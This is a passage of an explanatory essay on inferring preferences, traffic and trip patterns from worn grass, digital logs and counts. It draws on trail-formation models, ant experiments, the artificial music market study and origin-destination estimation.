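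Slope and alignment explained soil loss better than popularity did, because water running down a steep, badly angled trail carries soil away however few people ride there. Soil loss per ride also can't be calculated, because the soil had years to wash away and the ride figures cover only six months. Width was a better indicator of how many people used a trail. Busier trails were wider, and official trails averaged 1.1 metres, compared with 0.7 metres for unofficial ones. But the best model explained only a fifth of the variation in width, and machines had cut some of the official trails, so riders did not produce all of the width.

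Trail width also levels off as traffic increases. Burrus-Bammel and Bammel, in a chapter of Peine's *Proceedings of a Workshop on Unobtrusive Techniques to Study Social Behavior* (1984), describe how More compared trail widths with readings from pressure-plate counters. Width was related to traffic and could be used to distinguish light use from heavy, but not moderate use from heavy, which is consistent with a saturating curve.

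*Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell and colleagues, 1966), a guide to research without interviews, calls all of these erosion measures, which use the selective wear of some material. Accretion measures use deposits that build up. The book's best-known erosion measure comes from Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry, where the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks needed replacing every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. In the version in Conjointly's textbook, *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, the museum laid new tiles to measure popularity, but in *Unobtrusive Measures* the staff were only replacing worn ones.

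The replacement rate is a better measure of traffic than how worn the floor looks. Each new tile starts unworn and doesn't recover from wear, so if tiles wear out after roughly the same number of footsteps, twice the traffic means twice as many replacements, and saturation doesn't hide the difference. But the rate measures footsteps rather than people. Visitors waiting for an egg to hatch probably shuffle about more than those strolling past a steam engine, so the rate may overstate the chicks' popularity.

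For accretion, Webb and colleagues cite an investigator who estimated whisky drinking in an officially dry town by counting empty bottles in ashcans. Bottles have an advantage over worn grass because the hundredth is as easy to count as the first. But the count doesn't give the number of drinkers, and it depends on when the rubbish was last collected. Researchers can control the timing by clearing the deposit themselves. Burrus-Bammel and Bammel repeat a suggestion from *Unobtrusive Measures* to dust the glass fronts of exhibits for noseprints each night and then wipe the glass clean. The height of the smudges also gives a rough idea of the visitors' ages.

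Webb and colleagues call the flaws of such methods serious and say that no research method is free of bias. They recommend combining measures that have different weaknesses, and giving less weight to those known to pick up more irrelevant variation. On the campus, it makes sense to pair wear with a headcount. Wear builds up over months but eventually saturates. A headcount avoids that problem, but it covers only the hours when somebody is there to count.

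### Calibrating wear against counts

Park researchers have used such pairs since at least the 1960s. Burrus-Bammel and Bammel report that James and Ripley (1963) put pneumatic traffic counters across the entrances to recreation sites while observers counted the visitors. Once the researchers had an equation relating the two counts, they could leave the counters running without observers, but the equation worked only for the site that produced it. An equation for grass would surely be limited to its own site too, given the gap between Cole's fern and his sedge.

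Suppose the planner picks three points on minor paths across the lawn, all on the same turf in similar light, and has someone count passes there at different hours on several ordinary weekdays. The averages are 20, 80 and 200 passes a day. She scores wear from 0 for untouched grass to 1 for ground as worn as it can get, and records 0.18, 0.42 and 0.68. Each pair gives an estimate of IT:

IT = G / (n(1 − G))

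The answers, about 0.011, 0.009 and 0.011, are close enough to suggest that the formula fits this turf. If they had risen or fallen steadily with traffic, she should have dropped the formula and drawn a curve through her own points. Turf under trees or on a slope needs its own counts and curve.

Now she scores the students' strip at 0.86, give or take 0.02. Combining the ends of that range with the lowest and highest values of IT gives about 480 to 810 passes a day. She should use the whole range in any later calculation rather than a single figure of 600, because the data fit 500 or 800 nearly as well.

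For a single path, it is better to stand beside it and count people. Calibration is useful when a campus has forty paths but only enough staff to watch five. It then makes sense to count people directly on the most worn paths, where wear is the least informative about traffic, and to estimate traffic on the quiet paths from the calibration curve.

Counts can also show how much people walk off the mapped paths. Van Rosmalen, Homberger and colleagues (2025), in *Directing recreation pressure via pathways allows for coexistence of recreation and nature*, studied a Dutch beach where visitors had made their own paths through young dunes. They identified four main paths on the ground, then traced their edges on drone photographs, defining a path as an area where footprints overlapped too much to tell apart. They also divided the beach into 11 sections and counted the people in each during five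 15-minute periods over two days in July. Of 407 visitors, 80.6 percent were on one of the four paths, and 46.2 percent were on the busiest.

The paths therefore showed where most people went, but a planner who looked only at them would have missed nearly one visitor in five. Van Rosmalen and colleagues were interested in plants and did not fit a curve of wear against traffic, and four paths would have been too few to fit one. The weather was mostly dry and sunny during the counts, so the shares might be different on a wet day in March.

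Converting passes to people requires knowing how often each person crosses. Suppose the strip gets 600 passes a day and an interviewer stops walkers at random to ask how often they cross. Half say once a day and half say four times. Then 300 passes come from people who cross once, which is 300 people, and 300 come from people who cross four times, which is 75 people, for a total of 375. Dividing 600 by the average answer, 2.5, gives only 240 people, which is too low because the interviewer is four times as likely to meet a person who crosses four times as one who crosses once.

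The answers may also be wrong. Godbey, writing in the same workshop proceedings, reports that people asked how often they took part in an activity over the past year often overstated it by 200 or 300 percent. A day's crossings should be easier to remember than a year's activity, but any exaggeration would make the planner underestimate how many people use the strip. She will also miss the residents and the wheelchair users, however carefully she counts there.

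### Digital logs

In a digital log, the six-hundredth click adds as much to the total as the first, and it stays there until someone deletes it. With no saturation or regrowth to account for, the planner can count the events a server recorded without using a curve.

Traces alone don't show how many people left them. The ride figures for Nerang came from Trailforks, an app on which cyclists log their rides. An average of 372 rides in six months could mean 372 people who each rode once, or about 14 who rode every week. Usernames would narrow this down, but two people can share an account and one person can have several.

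Even an exact count of logged rides does not give the total number of rides, because some go unlogged. Paper registers at trailheads have the same weakness. When Lucas sent observers to five trailheads in the Selway-Bitterroot Wilderness in the 1970s, only 28 percent of visitors signed, far fewer than earlier studies had suggested. Comparisons between trails are still valid if the share of people who log is the same everywhere. It may not be at Nerang, since riders on unauthorised trails have a reason not to log their rides. If they logged less often, the true gap in traffic was smaller than 372 to 56.

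A log that identifies people more precisely would help. If students swipe personal cards at the library door, the planner can count distinct cards as well as swipes. She might find that 600 swipes came from 410 students, but she still would not know which of them had crossed the grass.

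## Separating preference from following earlier traces

Even if the planner knew that exactly 410 students had crossed the lawn, she could not count their crossings as 410 independent opinions about where a path should run. Every student after the first saw marks left by earlier crossings, and some walked where they did because of those marks.

### Two equally good routes

Suppose an oak stands on the lawn, and students can pass it on the north side or the south side. The routes are equally long and pleasant, and nobody prefers either. Each route starts with one mark. Each student then picks a route with probability equal to its share of all the marks so far, and adds a mark to it.

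The first student is equally likely to go either way. If she goes north, that route has two of the three marks, so the next student goes north with probability 2/3. The chance that both go north is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both go south is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one each. The pattern holds for any number of students. A particular sequence in which k of n students go north has the probability

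k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. With 600 students, every count from 0 to 600 is equally likely.

In the long run, the north route's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so a split of 90 to 10 or more uneven, in favour of either route, arises 20 percent of the time. If the 600 students had ignored the marks and tossed coins, the north share would have been between 46 and 54 percent about 95 percent of the time, and a 90 to 10 split would practically never have happened. Mathematicians call the mark-following process a Pólya urn, after a version in which someone draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

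The split also stabilizes, which makes it look like a preference. Once 100 students have crossed, one more changes the share by less than a percentage point. A planner who started watching then might see about 85 percent of students go north, week after week, and reasonably conclude that students prefer the north side.

The problem gets worse when students follow earlier marks more strongly. If they choose each route with probability proportional to the square of its number of marks, the second student follows the first with probability 4/5 instead of 2/3, and nearly all students eventually take the same route.

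*Group Behavior as a Complex System*, from Indiana University's Percepts and Concepts Laboratory, lists three reasons people in a group may choose alike: they were similar to begin with, they want to conform, or early choices changed the environment and made the same choice more attractive to others. Only the first reason would justify inferring a shared preference from a popular route.

People can conform strongly even when following others has no practical advantage. *Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (Moussaid, Garnier and colleagues, 2009) recounts an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran on the streets of New York. One person staring at something led 40 percent of passers-by to look the same way. Five people staring raised that to 80 percent, and fifteen raised it to 90 percent.

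Traces are harder to interpret when earlier users have changed the environment. Students who go north because others have flattened the grass there prefer the north route as it is now, but they would like the south route just as much if the early walkers had flattened that one instead. A planner who could give either route the same surface needs to know which one students would choose if the ground were equally good on both.

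### How walkers respond to a trail

The 1997 model by Helbing and colleagues, whose ground equation relates wear to traffic, also has a rule for how walkers respond to that wear. Every worn patch of ground attracts a walker, and nearby patches attract more than distant ones. The total attraction at a place r is

V(r) = Σ G(r′) × exp(−distance from r to r′ / σ)

where G(r′) is the wear on patch r′ and σ is the distance over which walkers can see trails. The walker then compromises between her destination and the trails. Helbing, Schweitzer and colleagues, in *Active Walker Model for the Formation of Human and Animal Trail Systems*, a longer account of the same approach, write the compromise as a sum of two arrows:

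direction of walking ∝ (arrow of length 1 towards the destination) + ∇V

The second arrow, ∇V, points in the direction where the attraction of trails increases fastest. If the library is due north and a trail to the east pulls half as strongly as the library, the student sets off about 27 degrees east of north. Her footsteps then add wear on that side, which pulls the next student a little further east.

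On ground without trails, the simulated walkers head straight for their destinations. They later start using one another's trails. Busy trails attract more walkers, while regrowth erases little-used ones. Trails that run close together merge, so people with different destinations share part of the way. If existing trails offer little advantage, the direct routes survive. If the advantage is very large, the result is the shortest network that connects all the destinations, which forces many walkers to take detours. With realistic settings, the network falls between these extremes. The simulations reproduced a small island of untouched grass in the middle of the trail system on the Stuttgart campus, where trails part and rejoin, which Helbing and colleagues had not expected.

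The merging of paths matters most to a planner. If students from two halls walk to the library, the stretch they share may run between the two direct lines, where neither group would have chosen to walk on fresh grass. Its position is then a compromise, and its heavy wear does not mean that anyone particularly wanted a path there.

Trails can form even when walkers have no destinations. In *Computer Simulations of Pedestrian Dynamics and Trail Formation*, Helbing, Molnár and Schweitzer released 100 simulated walkers with no destinations and no memory in the middle of a grid. The walkers tended to step towards the strongest marks in view, with some random steps. After 5,000 time steps, they had formed a network of major and minor trails and kept to it. This is an extreme case, since real pedestrians do have destinations, but any destinations an observer inferred from that network would be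 false.

### Walkers who plan the cheapest route

Walkers in these models react to the trails they can see nearby, but someone who knows the campus is more likely to plan ahead. Wallace and Berdahl (2026), in *Trail systems self-organize through individual route optimization*, gave their simulated walkers a complete map. Each of ten walkers finds the route to its destination with the lowest total penalty, follows it to the end, and then gets a new destination. The penalty per unit of distance ranges from C_ground on an untouched patch to C_trail on a fully worn one, and it can represent effort, discomfort, obstacles or social disapproval.

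The ground can sustain only so much trail. In each time step, W walkers each create an amount τ+ of new trail, and every fully worn patch loses an amount τ−. If ℒ is the total amount of trail, creation and loss balance when Wτ+ = ℒτ−, which gives the most trail that the walkers can maintain:

ℒ* = Wτ+/τ−

Wallace and Berdahl call this the trail budget. With ten walkers, τ+ = 0.04 and τ− = 0.001, the budget is 400 fully worn patches, or 1 percent of a 200-by-200 grid. Twice as many walkers could maintain twice as much trail, but the same ten could also do this if the turf recovered half as fast. The extent of a network is therefore no better a guide to the number of its users than wear at a single spot.

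The simulated walkers also concentrated their trails in places they had no preference for. In one set of simulations, every destination was a random point, and anyone who walked off one edge reappeared at the opposite edge, so no place was more central than another. Sometimes the trails spread evenly, but sometimes they converged on a single spot. Walkers only passed through that spot on their way elsewhere, but a planner might mistake it for a popular meeting place.

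#### The angle at which people leave a path

The shape of a network contains information about costs. Suppose a student is walking along a straight trail, and her destination is off to one side, at a distance h from the line of the trail. If she leaves at an angle φ, she covers h/sin φ over rough ground but saves h/tan φ on the trail. Compared with staying on the trail until she is level with her destination, her cost is lower or higher depending on

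C_ground × h/sin φ − C_trail × h/tan φ

This expression is smallest when cos φ = C_trail/C_ground. The best angle, which Wallace and Berdahl call the critical angle, is therefore

φ = arccos(C_trail/C_ground)

If rough ground takes twice as much effort per metre as the trail, she should leave the trail at 60 degrees. If it takes four times as much, she should stay on the trail longer and leave at about 76 degrees. If both take the same effort, the angle is zero, so the trail makes no difference and she should head straight for her destination from the start.

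Wallace and Berdahl did not expect every junction to match the formula, because simulated trails bend and vary in wear. They ran simulations with cost ratios from 1.25 to 65 and measured how far the least-cost routes turned away from the direction of the destination. The 90th-percentile angle in each network rose almost linearly with the critical angle.

They also derived a prediction for real pavements. Helbing had observed that pedestrians cut a new path across grass when the paved route is at least 30 percent longer. People would do this if they treated a metre of grass as equivalent to 1.3 metres of pavement, and their best route would then leave the pavement at an angle of arccos(1/1.3), or about 40 degrees. Desire paths should therefore tend to leave pavements at about that angle, and new ones are likely to appear where a pavement points more than 40 degrees away from where people are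 going.

Nobody has yet checked this prediction against real paths. It is not very sensitive to the 30 percent figure, since thresholds of 20 and 40 percent would give angles of about 34 and 44 degrees. Real junctions could differ for other reasons, such as a bench, a kerb or a muddy corner. If the prediction is correct, a planner could estimate how much the students mind walking on grass by measuring the angle at which their strip leaves the pavement, without counting anyone, but she would not know whether they mind the mud or the residents' disapproval.

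#### Efficient networks, and more than one of them

To assess how good the networks were, Wallace and Berdahl next varied how easily trails formed and compared the total amount of trail with the average effort of travelling between destinations. No network made travel easier than another without using more trail. Each walker took its own easiest route, without trying to build a good network.

The evidence supports calling these networks efficient, but the researchers go a little too far in calling them optimal. They compared the simulated networks with one another and did not calculate the best possible network for each amount of trail, so they would have missed any better layout that this process never produces. A planner could still reasonably expect worn paths to connect the places people visit without wasting much trail.

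But an efficient network may not be the only one that could have formed. Wallace and Berdahl repeated simulations at least 64 times, changing only the walkers' starting points and keeping the destinations and ground the same. For some layouts of destinations, every run developed towards the same network. For others, chance events early in the run led to one of several distinct networks, each apparently stable and some more efficient than others.

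This conflicts with the earlier work of Helbing and colleagues, who thought that chance events shape the trails of some ants, while the final trails of pedestrians follow from their destinations, the traffic between them, and two parameters. The planning walkers of 2026 also had definite destinations, but history still affected their trails. In the 1960s, Michigan State University let students wear paths into new parts of its campus and then paved those paths. Wallace and Berdahl think the paths connected the buildings efficiently, but that a different set might have formed just as naturally. They also think taller or wetter grass would have produced fewer paths with longer detours.

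#### Dense trails on costly ground

Several ecologists have noticed that animal trails are denser in woodland than in open country, and concluded that animals visit open country less. Wallace and Berdahl suggest another explanation. Pushing through undergrowth is hard work, so animals in a wood tend to reuse a trail, which keeps it open. On open ground they can walk anywhere, so the same number of animals may spread out and leave few lasting trails.

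In their simulations, difficult ground produced more extensive trails only when the trail budget was low. With a larger budget, it generally produced a sparser network, because walkers accepted longer detours to stay on existing trails. So a planner cannot assume that dense trails mean difficult ground, either. On the campus, she can avoid the mistake by comparing traffic only between places with similar ground. Otherwise, a bare track through a boggy corner might seem to show a stronger preference than scattered crossings of a dry lawn, even if more people crossed the lawn.

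All of these results come from simulations in which everyone knows the whole map, behaves alike and walks on uniform ground. Wallace and Berdahl list these assumptions as limitations.

### Students, ants and songs

In experiments, people bend their routes towards other people's trails. Goldstone, Jones and Roberts (2004), in *Group Path Formation*, divided 59 undergraduates into eight groups and had them travel between three or four cities on a computer map. The students earned points for reaching a city and lost points for every square they crossed. They lost fewer points on squares that anyone in the group had visited more often, with recent visits counting more, and those squares looked brighter on the screen.

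In every arrangement of cities, the students left the straight lines between cities and moved towards the shortest network connecting them all, called a minimal Steiner tree, but never fully reached it. They also deviated more when travelling from one city to another than on the way back. A worn strip on a lawn does not show which way people were walking, so it can hide this kind of difference.

Goldstone and Roberts (2006), in *Self-organized trail systems in groups of humans*, compared the results of such experiments with the active walker model. The model accounted for the gradual merging of trails and roughly where people stepped. They had to correct it in two ways, because people treated horizontal and vertical directions on the map differently from diagonals, and paid more attention to how hard the ground was to cross as they neared their destination.

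These experiments are good evidence that people will take a detour to save effort, but weaker evidence about how strongly people follow a path on an actual lawn, because the researchers decided how much easier a visited square would be to cross.

#### Two branches of a bridge

Ants provide a cleaner test because researchers can limit a colony to two routes. Many ants lay pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants, as they walk. In the standard experiment, a bridge with two branches connects the nest to food. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that colonies of the black garden ant consistently chose the shorter branch, with a large majority of the foragers using it. No ant needs to compare the branches. According to IRIDIA's *Behavior of real ants*, a page from a Brussels research laboratory, pheromone accumulates faster on the shorter branch because ants take less time to walk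 it, and it then accumulates even faster because ants prefer stronger trails.

That explanation is incomplete for black garden ants. Beckers and colleagues compared mathematical models with their data and found that U-turns, in which some ants turned back partway along a path, contributed much more to the colony's choice than laying trail in both directions did. The choice therefore depended partly on individual ants reacting to the path itself, not just to the pheromone on it.

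Features unrelated to the destination can also affect which path gets more use. In *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence*, black garden ants walked up a Y-shaped maze with equal pheromone on both arms. When the arms left the stem at equal angles, 47 percent of the ants chose the right arm. When one arm continued straight ahead and the other turned off at 90 degrees, 73 percent went straight. On a real trail, pheromone from those ants would attract more ants, so the angle of the fork could lead to a much larger difference. Similarly, a student hall door that faces slightly north could give one side of the oak an early advantage that grows.

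#### Eight histories of the same music market

The difficulty with people is that history happens only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this by running several histories at once. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight "worlds" that developed separately, and they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in every world.

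Participants who could not see download counts chose independently, so their choices measured how much people liked each song. The researchers could then compare that measure with the results when people could see earlier choices.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than they were among the independent participants. The hits also differed more from world to world than they did between random samples of independent participants. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

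Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs scattered over a grid in a random order for each participant, then with the songs listed in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both the inequality between songs and the disagreement between worlds were greater in the second version. The list made popularity more noticeable, but it also put popular songs where people would look first, so some participants may have chosen them without caring what others thought. Anyone who infers preferences from a website with a ranked list faces the same ambiguity.

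The researchers suspected that influence is stronger in real markets, where there are advertisements and critics, and friends can discuss what they like. Even with the experiment's milder influence, the download counts from one world would have been a poor guide to how people ranked the middling songs.

#### When people avoid the crowd

People do not always follow others. Goldstone, Roberts and Gureckis, in *Emergent Processes in Group Behavior*, describe experiments in which people competed for food tokens in a virtual world where one area received 65 percent of the food. When participants could see the food but not each other, 73 percent of them gathered in the richer area. When they could see each other but not the food, only 62 percent did, apparently because people avoided places that already looked crowded.

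Traces might also repel people. A resident looking for a quiet spot may avoid grass that others have flattened, and a photographer may avoid a viewpoint with a worn path leading to it. The marks would then be spread more evenly than people's preferences, and a planner would underestimate how much people like the best spot.

### Pooled knowledge and lock-in

There is still a good case for trusting traces. Wallace and Berdahl point out that a trail system combines the decisions of many individuals, sometimes over generations. Walkers reinforce the routes that work, and the others fade, so a newcomer can use the trails without knowing the landscape. Moussaid and colleagues describe how an ant colony can find the better of two food sources in this way. Ants lay more pheromone after visiting rich food, which attracts more ants. If the food runs out, they stop laying pheromone and the trail evaporates.

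The argument for inferring preferences from many people's traces resembles the one for averaging many people's guesses. Goldstone and Gureckis (2009), in *Collective Behavior*, recount the best-known example, in which the average of 787 fair visitors' guesses of an ox's weight was within 1 percent of the truth. Those visitors guessed independently, but people who follow a trail are influenced by those who walked it before them.

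In the Pólya urn model, the variance of the north route's share approaches 1/12 as more students cross. If n students instead choose independently by tossing coins, the variance is 1/(4n), which equals 1/12 when n is 3. The footprints of 600 students who follow one another in this way are therefore no more reliable than those of three students who choose independently.

An early pattern can persist because later people follow it, even where another would serve them as well or better. This is called lock-in, and how serious it is depends on how much better the alternative is. Digg, a news website, displayed the stories with the most votes more prominently. Moussaid and colleagues interpreted the votes as sorting stories by how interesting the community found them. The music experiment supports this interpretation for the very best and very worst items, but it gives little reason to trust the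 order of the rest, since eight groups drawn from the same population ended up with different orders.

A bad enough result can break a pattern. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* describes field experiments in which Argentine ants established trails to sugar water. When the researchers replaced it with a sweet but poisonous bait, the ants abandoned those trails. But students who walk on the north side of the oak have no comparably strong reason to switch to an equally good route on the south side, or even to one that is five seconds faster.

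Fading can help a group escape an old pattern, but it does not necessarily make the trace a better record of what individuals want. In Goldstone and Gureckis's simulations with the active walker model, trails that never faded kept the group on its earliest paths, the straight lines between destinations. The most efficient network developed when trails were easy to see but faded quickly, because walkers could gradually merge them. Yet the straight lines recorded more faithfully where each person wanted to go. Planners should therefore look for different ground depending on whether they want an efficient network or evidence of individual wishes.

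Fading also cannot reveal a good route that nobody has tried. If gardeners have removed a hedge that once blocked the south side of the oak, students may keep walking around the north side for years without finding out that the south side is open.

### Ways to remove the effect of following

#### Start again on a clean surface

Researchers who study ants can remove earlier trails by replacing the ground. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, groups of 1,000 workers explored a circular arena with a paper floor, and the researchers replaced the paper after each trial so that no group could follow another's trail. On a campus, fresh snow and new turf cover old paths, though students will remember where they used to walk.

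Wading through snow is much harder than walking in existing footprints, so by Wallace and Berdahl's reasoning people will follow each other more closely in snow than on grass. The path at the end of a snowy day may show little more than the route the first person took. It is better for the planner to note the first set of footprints after each of several snowfalls. If the first walker goes north after 11 of 12 snowfalls, the probability of getting at least that many by coin toss is only 0.3 percent. If the first walker goes north after 7 of the 12, the probability is 39 percent, and the planner has no good evidence of a preference. The planner should also make sure that the first walker was not the same person every time.

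#### Give more weight to early users

Helbing's simulated walkers went straight to their destinations until there were trails to attract them, which is a reason to count early choices more heavily than later ones. But early footsteps on turf are invisible, and by the time the grass shows a line, students can already follow it. The planner would need a camera, or a morning with frost or heavy dew, to record the choices people made before the line appeared.

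Early users may also be unusual. Those who cross in the first week of term include new students who have not yet found the route they like best. Timestamped click logs make early choices easy to identify, but a website's first users are often enthusiasts whose tastes differ from those of later users. Giving early users more weight reduces the effect of following, but it also makes the sample smaller and possibly less representative.

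#### Hide popularity, or vary it at random

The designer of a website can hide the counts from some visitors, as Salganik and colleagues did, and shuffle the order of the items. These visitors' choices are then much closer to independent opinions. But if everything is hidden, people can't learn from each other. In another experiment that Goldstone, Roberts and Gureckis describe, groups looked for the highest-scoring number between 0 and 100. On an easy problem with one peak, groups whose members saw all the guesses found the best answer fastest. On a harder problem with three peaks, groups did better at first if most people saw only a few neighbours' guesses, because they kept exploring longer.

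Showing people false download counts directly measures how strongly they follow earlier choices, since any extra downloads for a song with an inflated count must come from the count. It can also cause lasting distortion. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers inverted the true popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. A designer who shows false counts should vary them from one visitor to the next and keep the resulting downloads out of the public totals.

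The planner can't hide a strip of bare earth, but could mow a strip of equal width on each side of the oak so that both routes look equally inviting for at least the first few days.

#### Fit a model that includes following

Another approach is to leave the trace visible and estimate its effect. A simple model is

odds of going north = q × (north marks / south marks)^b

Here q measures preference. It is the odds when both routes have the same number of marks, so q = 1 means no preference. The exponent b measures following. It is 0 if people ignore the marks, 1 if they respond as in the Pólya urn, and negative if they avoid the busier route.

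Even a complete record of one lawn, with the exact time of every crossing, could not distinguish preference from following. Suppose the planner thinks that students choose independently and considers every possible share of north-preferring students equally likely. The probability of any particular sequence of n crossings, k of them north, is then k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, exactly as in the urn, where nobody has a preference and everyone follows. No sequence, however long, could therefore favour one explanation over the other, which is called a failure of identifiability.

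Observing several fresh starts separates preference from following, because the early marks will sometimes be mostly on the north route and sometimes mostly on the south. Suppose the planner records footprints after many snowfalls. When both routes have the same number of footprints, 60 percent of students go north, so the odds are 1.5 and q = 1.5. When the north route has four times as many as the south, 86 percent go north. Those odds are about 6, or 1.5 × 4, so b is 1. When the south route has four times as many, the model predicts odds of 1.5/4, or 27 percent going north. If she observes about that percentage, students have a mild preference for north and follow each other strongly. If 60 percent went north in all three situations, she would have no evidence of following.

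Even weak following exaggerates a real preference. With q = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the north route's long-run share is 69 percent, although only 60 percent would go north if the marks were equal. Correcting for this lowers the planner's estimate to 60 percent.

The planner can apply the same approach to a whole network by guessing a set of destinations, simulating the trails that walkers would produce, and keeping the guess if those trails resemble the real ones. One set of destinations can produce several stable networks, so she should simulate each guess many times with different starting positions.

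Any such estimate can still mistake a shared circumstance for following. If the south side is icy one morning, the students will each go north to avoid the ice, and their footprints will look as though everyone had followed the first student. The planner should therefore record the state of both routes along with the footprints.

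## Telling several people's aims apart in one trace

A planner who has corrected for imitation may know how strongly walkers favour a route, but the walkers may have different aims. If they cross the same ground, their marks overlap, and she has to separate the marks before she can weigh one aim against another. She may not know how many people left them.

### One person or two

The cookie-crumb experiments that Jara-Ettinger and Schachner review started with crumbs left by one person. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people pictures of rooms laid out as seven-by-seven grids. Each room had three possible goals in its corners and up to three doors, and some had inner walls. A pile of crumbs on one square showed that somebody had passed through. Participants rated how likely this person was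 to have been heading for each goal and, if there were several doors, to have used each door.

The researchers compared these ratings with a model that adds up possible pasts, much as the robot does in Alice's room:

p(scene | door, goal) = Σ p(scene | path) × p(path | door, goal)

The last factor is the behaviour model, which makes efficient paths more probable. The factor before it is the trace model, which treats the person as equally likely to drop the crumbs on any square of the path. A path of eight squares that includes the pile therefore gets 1/8, and a path that misses it gets 0.

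Across 23 pictures, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94. People were also unsure where the model's predictions were uncertain. A statistical rule that used only surface features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, correlated with the ratings at 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to participants' answers.

In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The model explained the drawings thousands of times better than random wandering did, though random wandering is a weak comparison. The doors and goals in the drawings also closely matched the first group's ratings, with a correlation of 0.89, which is better support for the idea that people judge aims by working out what happened.

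Each room in the third experiment had two piles of crumbs, and the task was to judge whether one person or two had been there. The model compares all the single paths that explain both piles with all the pairs of paths that do. Suppose a room has one door and three equally likely goals, with a separate eight-square route to each. If both piles lie on the route to goal A, the probability for one person is 1/3 × 1/8, or 1/24. Two people would both have to be heading for A, and the probability for that is 1/9 × 1/16, or 1/144. One person is therefore six times as likely. If one pile lies on the route to A and the other on the route to B, there must have been two people, since nobody going straight to a goal would have passed both piles.

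The model's correlation with human judgments was lower here, at 0.76, and with only 15 pictures the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 0.91. The rule based on surface features had a correlation of 0.19. People and the model disagreed most when the evidence only slightly favored one answer.

All these figures measure how well the model agrees with participants, and both the model and the participants could be wrong about a real room. Participants also knew that there were at most two people and that everyone had walked directly to a single goal, while a planner looking at a lawn knows neither of these things.

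Detours can help an observer a little in telling people's aims apart. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that two identical designs are better evidence of copying if both are inefficient, because people seldom arrive at the same bad design independently. By the same reasoning, two lines of footprints with the same needless bend probably come from one person, or from one person following another.

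### Four paths that meet

The planner can't reconstruct each walker's route on a busy lawn, so she has to work with totals. Suppose that elsewhere on campus, four paths run in from the north, south, east and west and meet in the middle. Flower beds fill the corners, so everyone has to walk through the middle. A counter at the outer end of each path records 100 passages a day.

If 100 people walk between north and south and another 100 between east and west, the counter on each of the four paths reads 100, and the paths are equally worn. The same is true if 100 walk between north and east and 100 between south and west.

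The current layout is already the best possible one for people who walk straight across, but diagonal paths through two of the flower beds would save people who turn in the middle 29 percent of the distance. If the planner built those diagonals and everyone walked straight across, she would dig up two flower beds for paths that nobody used.

There are six pairs of ends and only four counts:

- north: NS + NE + NW = 100
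- south: NS + SE + SW = 100
- east: EW + NE + SE = 100
- west: EW + NW + SW = 100

These equations require NS to equal EW, NE to equal SW, and NW to equal SE, and the three shared values to add up to 100. If trips are counted in whole numbers, 5,151 answers are possible. Even knowing the four averages exactly would not rule out any of them, so the answer is not identifiable.

Other evidence could settle it with little effort. People who turn tend to cut the corner, so trampled edges on only two of the beds would suggest which way they turn. The planner could also stand at the north end and ask people where they are going. One end is enough, because the planner can calculate the other flows from the equations. If half are going south, then NS is 50, and so is EW.

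### Estimating trips from traffic counts

Transport engineers have the same problem with whole cities. They want a trip table, or origin-destination matrix, which lists how many people travel between each pair of places, but they usually have only vehicle counts from certain roads. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) calls the problem "massively underdetermined" and warns that a completely unrealistic table can match the counts perfectly. On the campus, such a table might show 400 people a day walking to the middle of the lawn and stopping there. Because real counts contain errors, an unrealistic table can even fit them better than a realistic one.

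The number of possible answers grows very fast. Hazelton (2015), in *Network tomography for integer-valued traffic*, imagines 52 junctions along a single road. Twenty-five vehicles join at each of the first two junctions, and one leaves at each of the other 50. More than 100 trillion ways of matching the departing vehicles to the junctions where they joined would produce the same counts.

Every method therefore adds assumptions. *Linearly Constrained Generalized Linear Models with Applications in Origin-Destination Estimation* (2026) describes three broad families of methods: those that choose the table with the highest entropy, those that use a form of least squares, and Bayesian methods, which start with probabilities for different tables. Van Zuylen and Willumsen (1980) used entropy in *The most likely trip matrix estimated from traffic counts*. Roughly, they looked for the table that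 individual trips could produce in the most ways, given the counts, the routes people take and any earlier information about the trips.

With no earlier information, this approach would assign about 33 trips to each of the six pairs on the campus. If an old survey suggested that people at each end were twice as likely to go straight on as to turn left, and twice as likely to go straight on as to turn right, it would assign 50 trips to each straight route and 25 to each of the others. Both calculations use the same counts, so the difference comes entirely from the survey. An even split is a reasonable guess without other information, but it isn't evidence that anyone turns.

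#### Counts that vary from day to day

Repeated counts contain more information than their average. If everyone from the north goes south, the north and south counts will match every day, at 93 on a quiet day and 108 on a busy one. If everyone from the north goes east, the north count will match the east count instead. Hazelton proved that, under fairly general conditions, such patterns are enough to identify the average number of trips on every route. The condition on the layout is that no two routes pass exactly the same set of counters, and the four paths meet it.

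Telling the aims apart may take a very long time in practice. Suppose a third of the people from the north go south, and the number of trips on each route varies independently with ordinary random (Poisson) variation. The correlation between the north and south counts is then also one third. But an estimate of that correlation from 30 days of counts could easily fall anywhere from 0 to about 0.6. After 400 days it would usually fall between 0.24 and 0.42.

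The independence assumption can also fail. Rain keeps everyone indoors, so all four counts fall together, which makes it look as if people were travelling between every pair of ends. The planner also needs daily counts, which wear on the paths can't provide because it adds the days together.

#### A good fit to the wrong trips

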